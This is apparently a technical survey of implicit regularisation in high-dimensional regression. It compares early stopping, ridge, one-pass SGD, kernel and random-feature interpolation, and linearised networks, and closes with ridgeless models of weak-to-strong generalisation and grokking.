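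Even when the signal is very sparse, the ℓ₁ norm, which most favours sparse solutions, does not give the best predictions. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, describe an earlier result for Gaussian features with a single nonzero coefficient and p = n². The minimum ℓ₁-norm interpolator has an error of order σ²/log n, while using q slightly above 1 gives an error close to σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm recovers the signal more readily, but it also concentrates the fitted noise on fewer coefficients, which makes predictions less accurate.

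## Early stopping against ridge: what has been proved

One can avoid an exact fit by stopping gradient descent early or by adding a ridge penalty. Two recent papers compare these methods. Their results seem opposed but are compatible, because they concern different signals and compare risks with different precision. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, by Jingfeng Wu, Peter Bartlett and three colleagues, proves that gradient descent dominates ridge, meaning that with a suitable stopping time its risk is at most a constant times that of ridge and, on some problems, far lower. Stark and Steinberger prove that gradient descent without a penalty cannot match tuned ridge, even with the best stopping time, except in degenerate cases.

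### A bound that both methods share

The dominance result requires features with independent, light-tailed components, which Bartlett and colleagues' theorem on benign overfitting also requires. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes t steps of size η ≤ 1/s_max, where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂. The total training time is ηt, and 1/(ηt) corresponds to the ridge penalty λ.

In a sample direction with eigenvalue s, gradient descent after t steps gives the same coefficient as ridge with the penalty

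s(1 − ηs)ᵗ / [1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ].

This penalty is never more than 1/(ηt), so gradient descent shrinks each sample direction no more than ridge with λ = 1/(ηt) does. It also keeps at most twice the fraction that ridge keeps, which limits its variance to four times that of ridge. The bias is harder to bound, because smaller errors in every sample direction can still combine into a larger prediction error. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* adapts Tsigler and Bartlett's proof for ridge by showing that its inequalities still hold with gradient descent's penalties. Their upper bound on the ridge risk, with 1/(ηt) in place of λ, therefore also holds for gradient descent.

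Two methods with the same upper bound can still have very different risks, so the comparison also needs a lower bound for ridge. The paper's lower bound holds on average when the coefficients along the principal directions of Σ have random signs. This assumption is much weaker than an isotropic prior, because it allows the signal to lie almost entirely in a few directions. However, averaging over signs removes cancellations that depend on particular signs. In the earlier example with two observations and a population correlation of −1, ridge had no bias at β = (2, 1), so the ratio of the two risks was unbounded. Reversing the sign of the component of β along (1, −1) gives (1, 2). Averaged over these two vectors, the squared bias is 0.50 for ridge and 0.64 for gradient flow, a ratio of only 1.27.

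The theorem also requires the signal energy to be at most bσ² for some constant b. Then for every λ ≥ 0 there is a stopping time at which, with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/c₀), the risk of gradient descent is at most c times that of ridge. The constant c depends only on b and on how heavy the tails of the features are. The proof has two cases:

- If the ridge variance is at least a constant times σ², gradient descent can stop at t = 0. It then predicts zero, and its excess risk is the signal energy, which is at most bσ².
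- Otherwise it stops at t = 1/(ηλ), and the shared upper bound is within a constant of the lower bound for ridge.

Ali and colleagues proved a factor of 1.69 under an isotropic prior and left the general case open. The new theorem settles that case for these features, but without a useful constant. Its proof multiplies the bias from the strong directions by more than 100, even before the comparison with the lower bound. The theorem shows how the risks scale, but not whether gradient descent is 5 per cent or several times worse on a particular dataset.

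*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* gives more general inequalities that connect gradient descent to ridge and hold for any data. They are coarser, but also cover mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that corresponds to other penalties.

### Saturation

Gradient descent can have a much lower risk than ridge because it fits strong directions more completely. In a direction where s is much larger than λ, ridge leaves a fraction of about λ/s of the signal unlearned, while gradient flow stopped at time 1/λ leaves exp(−s/λ). The difference matters most when the signal lies mainly in the leading directions. Statisticians call such a signal smooth because the leading directions often correspond to slowly varying functions.

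A standard class of problems is described by two numbers, a and r. The eigenvalues s_i of Σ fall like i^(−a), and the sum Σ_i s_i^(1−2r) β_i² is at most a constant. Here r measures smoothness, not the length of β. At r = 0 the condition requires only that the signal have finite energy, and at r = 1/2 it requires β to have finite length. With a = 2 and r = 2, the coefficients have to fall faster than roughly i^(−3.5).

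Ignoring the difference between Σ̂ and Σ for now, and writing x = s_i/λ, the squared bias of ridge in direction i is

s_iβ_i²/(1 + x)² = λ^(2r) · [x^(2r)/(1 + x)²] · s_i^(1−2r) β_i².

The factor in square brackets stays bounded for large x only if r ≤ 1. Within this range, a smoother signal makes the bias fall faster as λ shrinks. For r > 1, the bias falls like λ² however smooth the signal is, which is called saturation. For gradient flow, the factor in brackets is x^(2r) exp(−2x), which stays bounded for every r, so the bias always falls like λ^(2r) with λ = 1/t.

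The variance of both methods is of order λ^(−1/a)/n. With a = 2 and r = 2, the squared bias of ridge is of order λ². Balancing this against the variance gives a best λ of order n^(−0.4) and a risk of order n^(−0.8). The squared bias of gradient flow is of order λ⁴, so its best training time is of order n^(2/9) and its risk is of order n^(−8/9). *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* proves these rates for random inputs, and no method has a better worst-case rate over this class than n^(−8/9).

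Yao and colleagues suggested in 2007 that early stopping avoids saturation, but they could compare only upper bounds. In 2023, Li and colleagues gave the first proof that ridge saturates.

The paper calls ridge "polynomially" worse in such cases, but the gap can be modest at ordinary sample sizes. Ignoring constants, the ratio of the two rates is n^(4/45), which is about 1.8 for a thousand observations and 3.4 for a million. The ratio is larger for even smoother signals. The table gives the excess error at the training inputs, with both methods tuned, for an extreme case with fixed inputs, sample eigenvalues i^(−2), σ² = 1 and β = (1, 0, 0, …).

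| n | Ridge | Gradient flow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.00013 | 0.000023 | 5.6 |

At n = 1,000, the best ridge penalty is 0.034. It leaves 3.3 per cent of the leading coefficient unlearned and still has a variance of 0.0037, mostly from directions without signal. Gradient flow stopped at t = 4.5 leaves only 1.1 per cent unlearned, with less than half the variance.

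### Why tuned ridge wins under an isotropic prior

Under the isotropic prior that Stark and Steinberger assume, ridge with penalty λ* is the best possible filter. Rewriting the earlier expression for the risk in a direction with eigenvalue s, where a method leaves a fraction ψ unlearned, shows how much any other filter loses:

ψ²/λ* + (1 − ψ)²/s = 1/(s + λ*) + [(s + λ*)/(sλ*)] · [ψ − λ*/(s + λ*)]².

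The first term on the right is the risk of tuned ridge. The second is the extra risk from leaving any fraction other than λ*/(s + λ*). Unpenalised gradient descent leaves the fraction (1 − ηs)ᵗ, which generally cannot equal the ideal fraction in every direction at once.

Stark and Steinberger state that two distinct positive eigenvalues are enough to make the loss strict, whatever the step size. This is true for η ≤ 1/s_max, but larger steps allow an exception. With λ* = 1 and eigenvalues 1 and 2 + 2√2, two steps of size 1 − 1/√2 leave exactly the ideal fraction in both directions, because each step overshoots in the direction with the larger eigenvalue. No step size can achieve this with three or more distinct eigenvalues, so the exception hardly matters when p and n are large.

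The loss can be small. Suppose Σ̂ has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, Σ = I and λ* = 1. With risk measured in units of σ²/n, tuned ridge has a risk of 1. Gradient flow with the penalty λ* has a risk of

1 + (2/3)exp(−6t) + (1/3)exp(−3t),

which falls throughout training, as their theorem guarantees for any λ ≥ λ*.

| Training time t | Risk without a penalty | Risk with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
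| 0.67 | 1.015 | 1.057 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.001 |
| ∞ | 2.50 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, stopping at the best time brings the risk within 1.5 per cent of the optimum, and does so sooner than training with the penalty. However, training three times as long raises the risk by 40 per cent. With the penalty, further training never raises the risk. In this example, the main advantage of the penalty is not having to find the right time to stop.

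Stark and Steinberger illustrate this pattern with a simulation, but the parameters printed with their first figure are inconsistent. The caption gives σ² = 4, an expected squared length of 2 for β, p = 1,000 and n = 500. With these values, their formula λ* = (σ²/E‖β‖²)(p/n) gives 4, not the printed value of 1, which would be correct if n and p were swapped. The caption's distribution for β also has an expected squared length of 2,000, not 2. The theorem does not depend on the figure, but the figure's numerical values are not safe to use.

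In practice λ* has to come from the data. Write τ² = E‖β‖², m₁ = tr(Σ̂)/p and m₂ = tr(Σ̂²)/p. Averaging over the prior and the noise gives two equations:

- E‖y‖²/n = τ²m₁ + σ²
- E‖Xᵀy‖²/n² = τ²m₂ + σ²(p/n)m₁

Replacing the left-hand sides with their observed values and solving for σ² and τ² gives an estimate of λ*. Stark and Steinberger prove that this estimate is consistent when n and p grow in proportion, under conditions on the features and noise. The calculation takes about as much computation as one exact ridge fit, whereas cross-validation over a grid takes about one fit per candidate penalty.

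### Which result applies to which choice

Changing only the direction of β can reverse the ranking of the two methods. The next table shows this with the eigenvalues fixed at 2 and 0.5 and the squared length of β fixed at 2σ²/n. Each row gives the risk of both methods at their best settings, in units of σ²/n.

| Direction of β | Ridge | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Along the eigenvalue 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
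| Along the eigenvalue 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Either, with equal probability and one setting for both | 1.000 | 1.015 |

Gradient flow has 14 per cent less risk than ridge in the first row and 9 per cent more in the second. The last row has the same second moments as an isotropic prior, so tuned ridge must have the lower risk there. Stark and Steinberger's theorem covers this average but not the first row, where β is parallel to the leading eigenvector of Σ̂. All three cases are consistent with the dominance theorem, because its constant is large enough to permit a difference of 1.5 or 9 per cent.

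*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* shows that, under its assumptions, replacing ridge with early stopping loses at most a constant factor, and may bring a large gain if the signal lies mainly in the leading directions. Stark and Steinberger show that early stopping cannot replace the penalty without some loss when the signal is spread evenly, but Ali and colleagues' bound limits that loss to 21 per cent for gradient flow.

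Neither result gives a stopping time that a user can calculate without knowing the signal. If validation data are available, it makes sense to tune the penalty and the stopping time together. The search then includes both pure ridge and pure early stopping, so the user does not have to decide which signal is more plausible.

The dominance theorem also does not cover negative penalties. The paper conjectures that gradient descent would still dominate ridge with λ < 0 if the step size could lie between 1/s_max and 2/s_max. With such a step, (1 − ηs)ᵗ is negative in the leading directions when t is odd, so the estimate overshoots the minimum-norm interpolator in those directions, as ridge does with a negative penalty.

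### One pass through the data

Early stopping is not the only kind of implicit regularisation by an algorithm. One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each observation once, in the update

b_i = b_{i−1} + η_i x_i(y_i − x_iᵀb_{i−1}),

and then stops. Its regularisation comes from the step size and from the limited number of steps.

Zou and colleagues study a version with a constant step size that averages the second half of the iterates. They ask how many observations it needs to match ridge up to a constant factor in risk. For Gaussian features, it is enough to multiply the ridge sample size n by

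(1 + R²) · [tr(Σ)/(n s_n)] · log(A),

where R² is the signal energy divided by σ², s_n is the n-th eigenvalue of Σ, and A is the bracketed factor times R√n. If R² is constant, p is at most of order n and the eigenvalues fall like i^(−α) with α ≤ 1, this factor is of order log² n or less. If β also has no preferred direction, the same sample size is enough.

The bracketed factor reflects a real weakness of SGD. The step size cannot be much larger than 1/tr(Σ) if the run is to be stable, so a single pass barely learns directions with very low variance. For example, if two features have variances 1 and 0.00001, one pass over 1,000 observations with a step size of 1 learns about 1 per cent of the second coefficient. Ordinary least squares does not have this problem, and its excess risk is about 2σ²/n.

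In other problems ridge needs almost the square of the SGD sample size. Zou and colleagues construct one with the whole signal in the first direction and a long, flat tail whose squared variances sum to about 1. With a total penalty of λ, ridge has a squared bias of order λ² and a variance of order 1/(nλ²), so its risk cannot fall below order n^(−1/2). SGD fits the first direction exponentially fast, even with a step size small enough to leave the tail almost untouched, and its risk is close to order 1/n. If SGD has 1,000 observations, ridge needs roughly 20,000 to match it, ignoring constants.

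Their simulations with 200 features show both patterns. When all the coefficients equal 1, SGD needs a roughly constant multiple of the sample size that ridge needs. When the coefficients decay like i^(−10), SGD needs far fewer observations than ridge.

SGD can also beat full-batch gradient descent, even without noise. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* gives an example in which one direction has variance n^(−0.9) and coefficient n^0.45, so its signal energy is 1. At least n² − 1 other directions carry no signal and have total variance of about 1. SGD with a decreasing step size has risk of order (log n)/n or less. Full-batch gradient descent has risk of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, and so does the ridgeless solution.

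The effective penalty κ explains the second rate. The tail contributes about 1/n to κ, and the strong direction has variance n^(−0.9). The ridgeless fit therefore loses a fraction of about n^(−1)/n^(−0.9) = n^(−0.1) of the strong coefficient, and squaring this fraction gives n^(−0.2). Stopping early cannot remove the loss. The paper proves that, up to a constant and on average over inputs with symmetric distributions, the bias of gradient descent never falls below that of the ridgeless solution.

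Single-pass SGD avoids the hidden penalty because every observation is new. The tail parts of different observations are almost perpendicular, so the tail coefficients learned from earlier observations have almost no effect on the next prediction. The next residual therefore still reflects the whole remaining error in the strong coefficient. In full-batch training, by contrast, the tail coefficients gradually fit part of each response, which reduces the residuals before the strong coefficient is correct.

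With the step sizes in the theorem, SGD does not overtake the ridgeless solution in this example until n is about 10³⁰. Its squared bias is about exp(−n^0.1/log n), which is 0.75 at a million observations, compared with 0.04 for the ridgeless solution. The version that Zou and colleagues study, with a constant step size of 1/tr(Σ) and averaging over the second half of the iterates, has a squared bias of about 0.0035 at the same sample size. A single pass can therefore have an advantage at realistic sample sizes, but this depends heavily on the step sizes.

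Full-batch gradient descent dominates SGD when the eigenvalues of Σ decay fast enough and without long flat stretches. The paper requires that, for every threshold μ, the eigenvalues below μ sum to at most a constant times μ times the number of eigenvalues above μ. Power laws i^(−a) with a > 1 and exponential decay satisfy this condition, but the slowly decaying spectra that allow benign overfitting do not. A long tail that makes interpolating noise harmless can therefore also put full-batch training at a disadvantage.

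For power laws with a = 2, the worst-case risks over problems of smoothness r fall at these rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

| r | Ridge | One-pass SGD | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.29) |
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.80) |
| 2 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.89) | n^(−0.89) |

At r = 0.1, too much of the signal is in low-variance directions for SGD to learn it in one pass. At r = 2, ridge saturates. Gradient descent has the best possible rate in every row.

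Multi-pass SGD reduces to one-pass SGD when run for one epoch, and approximates gradient flow when run for many epochs with a tiny step size. With the number of epochs and the step size both tuned, it is therefore at least as good as either method. Whether it can be better than both on the same problem is an open question. How the algorithm reuses data also matters, since sampling observations at random with replacement is known to give no improvement over gradient descent.

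### Learning tasks in sequence

The strength of regularisation also has to change when a model learns many tasks in turn and cannot return to the data from earlier ones. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) compares two ways to limit how far each task moves the coefficients. One adds the penalty λ‖b − b_prev‖², where b_prev is the solution after the previous task. The other starts from b_prev and takes N gradient steps of size η without a penalty. The paper assumes that the features are independent with equal variance and that the true coefficients for each task vary randomly around a common mean.

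They prove that the best fixed step size after T tasks falls roughly like (ln T)/(NT). A short calculation gives the reason. Let the features have variance 1, and let u = Nη be small. Each task multiplies the squared distance to the mean coefficients by about 1 − 2u and adds an error of about Cu², where C depends on the noise and on how much the tasks vary. If the initial squared distance is D, the excess error after T tasks is about

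D exp(−2uT) + Cu/2,

which is smallest at u = ln(4TD/C)/(2T). A larger step forgets earlier tasks too quickly, and a smaller one leaves too much of the starting error. If there is no noise and every task has the same true coefficients, C is zero, and it is best to train each task to convergence.

With this step size, the error matches that of the best penalty to within a term of order 1/T. The two methods agree because each task changes the coefficients only slightly. When λ is large and Nη is small, ridge learns a fraction of about s/λ in each sample direction and gradient descent learns about Nηs, so the two fractions are nearly equal when λ = 1/(Nη). In an earlier paper, Karpel, Soudry and others found that the best λ grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, which is consistent with this result.

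The rule reduces the computation needed for tuning, because a user can find the best step size for 10 tasks and multiply it by 0.03 to get a value for 1,000. In experiments on handwritten digits, where the features are neither independent nor equally variable, the best step size still followed the (ln T)/T pattern.

The rule fails when the true coefficients keep changing systematically. Karpel and Soudry found numerically that when the coefficients oscillate from task to task, the best step size stays positive however many tasks there are, because the model has to follow the changes.

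Both methods also have a weakness when only a few coefficients differ from their starting values. For a single noiseless task with n < p, a penalty that is weak on those coefficients and strong on the rest can make the error arbitrarily small relative to the error of the best ordinary ridge penalty. Setting this penalty requires knowing which coefficients will change.

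## Random features, kernels and neural networks

A linear model can represent nonlinear functions if its features are nonlinear functions of the inputs. Kernel regression uses a fixed and often infinite set of such features, random-feature regression uses a random sample of them, and a neural network can change its features during training. The ridgeless theory carries over well to kernels and random features when the inputs have many dimensions, but it applies to neural networks only while their weights barely change from their initial values.

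### Kernels in high dimensions

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ(x) is the feature vector of input x. The dual formula for ridge uses the features only through their inner products, so the n × n matrix K(X, X) with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ) takes the place of XXᵀ. The functions φ(x)ᵀb form the kernel's function space, and the norm of a function is the length of the shortest b that represents it. The interpolator with the smallest norm is

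f̂(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs.

Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, study kernels of the form h(xᵀx′/d), where d is the input dimension and h is smooth and nonlinear. In high dimensions the curvature of h acts as a ridge penalty. For two different inputs, xᵀx′/d is close to zero, so h is close to the straight line h(0) + h′(0)xᵀx′/d. On the diagonal of the kernel matrix, xᵀx/d is close to τ = tr(Σ)/d, which is not small, and h(τ) exceeds the straight line by

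c = h(τ) − h(0) − h′(0)τ.

The kernel matrix is therefore close to h′(0)XXᵀ/d + cI plus a constant matrix. Apart from the constant matrix, this is the matrix for ridge regression on the original inputs with nλ = dc/h′(0). A linear kernel has c = 0, so it adds no implicit ridge penalty.

Liang and Rakhlin bound the variance by the sum of t/(t + c/h′(0))² over the eigenvalues t of XXᵀ/d. No term can exceed h′(0)/(4c), so more curvature lowers the bound. Their bound on the bias is small if the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fall quickly. The next table gives both bounds, without constants, for h(u) = exp(2u), 400 observations and 2,000 input dimensions.

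| Decay of the input variances | Hidden ridge c/h′(0), approximately | Variance bound | Bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.005 | 3.98 | 0.08 |
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Slow | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.61 |

The theorem requires d to be of the same order as n, the inputs to be linear transformations of vectors with independent entries, and the true function to lie in the function space. It gives only an upper bound, so it can show that interpolation works but not that it beats ridge.

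For each of the 45 pairs of handwritten digits, Liang and Rakhlin fitted labels of 1 and −1 with a Gaussian kernel and about 10,000 images. A penalty of zero had a lower test error than 0.1 or 1 for every pair, and on a finer grid from 0 to 1.28 it was best for all but one pair. Digit labels contain little noise, which favours a small penalty. The grid also had no negative values, so zero may have been the closest available value to a negative optimum.

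Interpolation can also fail in high dimensions. Liang and Rakhlin note that if the inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors with d of order n, both the variance and their bound on it are large.

When the dimension stays fixed as n grows, the inner products between different inputs do not become small, so the argument about the diagonal no longer applies. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) concludes that the excess risk does not tend to zero in this setting, and Li and Zhang (2023) also reach a negative conclusion in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*. These results agree with the limiting excess risk of σ²/d for the Laplace kernel, which is positive in every fixed dimension but small when d is large.

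### Sampling the features

Computing with an n × n kernel matrix is expensive for large n, so practitioners often replace the kernel's full feature set with P random features. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, show that sampling features has a regularising effect of its own. Their features are independent Gaussian random functions with mean zero and covariance K. Let F be the n × P matrix of feature values at the training inputs, divided by √P, so that FFᵀ equals K(X, X) on average. Ridge regression on these features gives the fitted values Ay, where

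A = FHFᵀ and H = (FᵀF + nλI)⁻¹.

Let the eigenvalues of K(X, X) be nŝᵢ, so that the ŝᵢ are on the same scale as λ. In the corresponding eigenbasis, the i-th row of F is √(nŝᵢ/P) times a vector of P independent standard normal variables. Let 1/λ̃ = n tr(H)/P. Leaving out one row at a time, as in the derivation of κ, shows that the i-th diagonal entry of A is close to ŝᵢ/(ŝᵢ + λ̃). The off-diagonal entries average to zero because reversing the sign of one row does not change the distribution of F.

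The trace of A supplies the equation for λ̃. Since FᵀFH = I − nλH, the trace is P − nλ tr(H), or P(1 − λ/λ̃). Setting this equal to the sum of the diagonal entries gives

λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/P) Σᵢ ŝᵢ/(ŝᵢ + λ̃).

At a new input x, the average prediction given the fitted values ŷ is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹ŷ. Substituting the average of A gives K(x, X)(K(X, X) + nλ̃I)⁻¹y. So on average the random-feature model predicts like kernel ridge regression with the larger penalty λ̃.

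At λ = 0, a positive λ̃ has to satisfy

Σᵢ ŝᵢ/(ŝᵢ + λ̃) = P.

If the kernel matrix has full rank, the left side falls from n to zero as λ̃ grows. For P < n the equation has exactly one positive solution, so the model acts as if it had a penalty. For P > n it has no positive solution, and λ̃ goes to zero with λ. In this case λ̃ is at most λP/(P − n), because the sum is at most n. The table shows the simplest example, with n = 100 and every ŝᵢ equal to 1.

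| Random features P | λ̃ at λ = 0 | λ̃ at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 |

Jacot and colleagues prove that for a fixed λ > 0 the average prediction differs from the kernel ridge prediction by at most a constant divided by P. The constant grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so the ridgeless case needs a separate argument. When λ = 0 and P ≥ n, the model fits the responses exactly, and its average prediction equals that of the kernel interpolator. When λ = 0 and P < n, the evidence for a match comes from experiments, including one with 100 images of the digits 7 and 9.

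These results concern the average over many draws of the features, and a single model can be far from that average. For small λ, the variance between draws contains the factor dλ̃/dλ, which tends to P/(P − n) for P > n. With n = 100 observations, this limit is 11 at P = 110 and about 1.1 at P = 1,000. The peak in test error at P = n therefore comes from the variance, not from the shrinkage of the average prediction.

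λ̃ and κ satisfy equations of the same form but measure different things. λ̃ compares P sampled features with the full kernel on the same training data, and it requires no assumption about where the data came from. κ compares a finite sample of data with the population. An interpolator with P > n has λ̃ = 0 but still has a positive κ. Because kernel ridge with penalty λ̃ has its own effective penalty κ, the two equations combine, for large n and P, into

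λ = κ(1 − df1/n)(1 − df1/P).

At λ = 0, df1 therefore equals the smaller of n and P, and this number determines the total shrinkage of the average prediction.

### When zero penalty is best

In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) calculate the error of a single random-feature model instead of an average. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and each feature applies an activation function g, such as max(u, 0), to a random projection of the input. The model is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. The numbers of features, observations and input dimensions grow in proportion to one another.

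In the ridgeless limit, bias and variance both become infinite at P = n, so the error peaks there even without label noise, when all of the error is bias. Both fall as P grows beyond n, so very wide models have the lowest error. With uncorrelated linear features, the bias instead rises with p because each new feature adds a coefficient to learn, whereas extra random features only improve the approximation to a fixed kernel.

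For very wide models, zero is the best non-negative penalty exactly when the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. The kernel approximation explains where the threshold lies. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and split the variance of g(Z) into μ₁² = (E[Zg(Z)])², which comes from the linear part of g, and a remainder μ⋆². The kernel matrix is then close to μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I, apart from a constant matrix. This amounts to ridge regression on the inputs with nλ = dμ⋆²/μ₁². The best value for uncorrelated inputs is nλ = dσ²/r², so the hidden penalty is already at least as large as the best one when

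r²/σ² ≥ μ₁²/μ⋆².

Mei and Montanari's formula for the critical ratio also contains n/d, but it simplifies to this value, which is about 2.75 for max(u, 0). With ten observations per input dimension, the hidden penalty is λ ≈ 0.036. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the best penalty is only 0.02, so adding an explicit penalty can only increase the test error. At a ratio of 1, the best penalty is 0.1, and a positive explicit penalty can reduce the error. The proposition in the paper reverses the two inequalities, but the paper's text and plots agree with the rule given here.

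Mei and Montanari first let the dimensions grow at a fixed positive λ and then let λ go to zero. They conjecture that the exact interpolator has the same error, but do not prove that the limits can be exchanged.

The model also learns only the linear part of the true function. To test this, Mei and Montanari compared a linear target with noise of variance 0.5 to two noiseless targets whose quadratic parts had the same variance. With 300 observations in 100 dimensions, the three test errors were very close. The quadratic part therefore counts as noise in the signal-to-noise ratio. Learning higher-degree polynomials with such fixed features takes far more data, more than order d² observations for the quadratic part.

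### Networks whose weights barely move

A neural network f(z; θ) with input z and weights θ is not linear in θ. But if training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Suppose that the network starts with outputs near zero. Training then becomes linear regression with features xᵢ = ∇f(zᵢ; θ₀) and coefficients β = θ − θ₀, which start at zero. As Hastie and colleagues explain, gradient descent on the squared error then leads to the minimum-norm interpolator, which here is the exact fit that moves the weights least. If the starting outputs are not near zero, training fits only the difference between them and the responses, and the initial function remains part of every prediction.

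One way to reach this linearised regime is to multiply the network's output by a large factor. Fitting the data then requires only a small change in the weights, which leaves the gradients almost constant. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Chizat and Bach that proves this under technical conditions. Diagonal linear networks with large starting weights are a simple example.

The gradient features do not have the independent components that the exact risk formulas assume. Researchers therefore assume universality, which here means that the error depends on the features mainly through their covariance, so Gaussian features with the same covariance give the same limit. Mei and Montanari found such a Gaussian equivalent for random features. The equivalent keeps the linear part of each feature and replaces the nonlinear remainder with independent noise of variance μ⋆².

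Hastie and colleagues also proved a case of universality. When Gaussian inputs pass through a random layer whose activation has no linear part, the limiting ridgeless risk is the same as for Gaussian features. In simulations with 200 observations and 100 input dimensions, the errors followed the theoretical curve for linear features. These theorems cover only particular models, however, and universality does not hold for every interpolator. For instance, the minimum-ℓ₁-norm fit can be benign with Gaussian features but not with random-sign features.

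### When the features change

Networks that learn useful features leave the linearised regime, and several steps of the theory then fail. The features at the end of training depend on the responses, including their noise, so the split into bias and variance, which holds X fixed and averages over the noise, no longer applies. Σ and β also change during training, so κ has no fixed value.

The solution may also minimise a different norm, such as the ℓ₁ norm in diagonal linear networks with small starting weights. Which norm is minimised can affect how much data a method needs. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Mohamadi and others that the number of samples needed for modular addition differs between networks with quadratic activations and a broad class of kernel methods.

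The ridgeless limit is still useful for modelling behaviour first seen in trained networks. Two papers from September 2026 use it to model weak-to-strong generalisation and grokking.

### A student trained on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a model trained on a weaker model's predictions outperforms the weaker model. Burns and others (2023) observed this when they fine-tuned a GPT-4-level language model on labels from a GPT-2-level one. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate when this happens for two ridgeless regressions, a teacher and a student, that use the same p features. The teacher fits n noisy observations, and the student then fits the teacher's predictions at m new inputs.

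The student's coefficients are the projection of the teacher's onto the row space of the new inputs. If m ≥ p, this space contains every direction, so the student's coefficients equal the teacher's. If m < p, the projection removes part of the teacher's signal and part of its error, and the student improves on the teacher if removing the error helps more than losing the signal hurts.

With uncorrelated features of equal variance, the projection keeps a share m/p of every direction. The expected risk of the student is then

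(m/p) · (teacher's risk) + (1 − m/p) · r²,

so the student wins only if the teacher predicts worse than zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi, whose assumptions make the signal much stronger than the noise, rule out any gain in this case. A graded spectrum is different because the projection keeps more of the high-variance directions.

Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variances fall like i^(−a) and that β has no preferred direction. With n proportional to p, the teacher's bias vanishes in the limit, leaving an error V from fitted noise that is spread over very many directions. A student with many labels, but far fewer than n, cannot learn this noise pattern, so the pattern acts as label noise of variance V. Interpolating such noise under a power law adds an error of (a − 1)V. The student's advantage is therefore V − (a − 1)V = (2 − a)V, the limit they derive. This advantage is positive only for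 a < 2.

Using very few labels loses too much signal, so m has a minimum when the noise is low. When m is proportional to p, the student performs better at every m < p if a ≤ 2, but only when m exceeds a certain fraction of p if a is between 2 and about 2.4. The simulations used p = 400 and n = 200.

| a | σ² | Number of labels at which the student wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | From about 18 |
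| 1.8 | 2 | Any number below p |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | From about 39 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and again from about 30 |

In a second model, the teacher and student use separate sets of random features, there is no label noise, and the teacher's error comes from having too few features. The student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features than the teacher. If the student has fewer labels than features, the number of labels must also lie in a bounded range. If it has more labels than features, the number of labels only has to exceed a threshold, provided the student has enough features.

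The exact thresholds depend on the penalty being zero. With a positive penalty, for example, a student with m ≥ p would no longer copy the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite other analyses that find the same effect with a ridge penalty or early stopping. The gain is relative to a teacher that fits its noise. With Gaussian noise and an isotropic Gaussian prior, tuned ridge on the teacher's own data has the lowest possible average error, so no student of this kind could beat it.

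### Grokking near interpolation

Boursier and colleagues explain grokking, the late fall in test error, by the slow decay of the starting weights under a small penalty. Kur and colleagues instead ask how much the test error can still change between an almost exact fit and an exact one. They study

‖y − Xb‖ + μ‖b‖_q,

where ‖b‖_q is the ℓ_q norm and μ > 0 is the penalty strength. The residual norm is not squared, so an exact fit can be optimal at a positive penalty. For the data point x = (2, 1) with y = 5 and q = 2, the solution has the form b = t(2, 1), and the objective is |5 − 5t| + μ√5·t. The minimum is at the exact fit t = 1 for every μ below √5.

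For independent Gaussian features and n proportional to p, Kur and colleagues calculate the limiting training error and coefficient error for every penalty strength. They take the ratio of these errors' rates of change at the point where exact fitting begins. A positive ratio means the last small reduction in training error also improves the estimate.

For the Euclidean norm, the ratio is zero without noise and negative with it, as is the derivative of the ridge risk at λ = 0. For q between 1 and 2, the ratio is positive if p is large enough compared with n and the true coefficients are sparse enough, and it grows as q falls or the coefficients become sparser. For the ℓ₁ norm, the ratio can be infinite without noise, when n is just large enough for exact recovery, but it is negative with noise.

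Kur and colleagues also trained diagonal linear networks with 2,000 observations and 10,000 features. Smaller starting weights and sparser targets gave larger late improvements, as the theory predicts. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the late improvement was larger when the output scale was smaller. The transformer result supports the theory much more weakly, because nobody knows which norm, if any, that training minimises.

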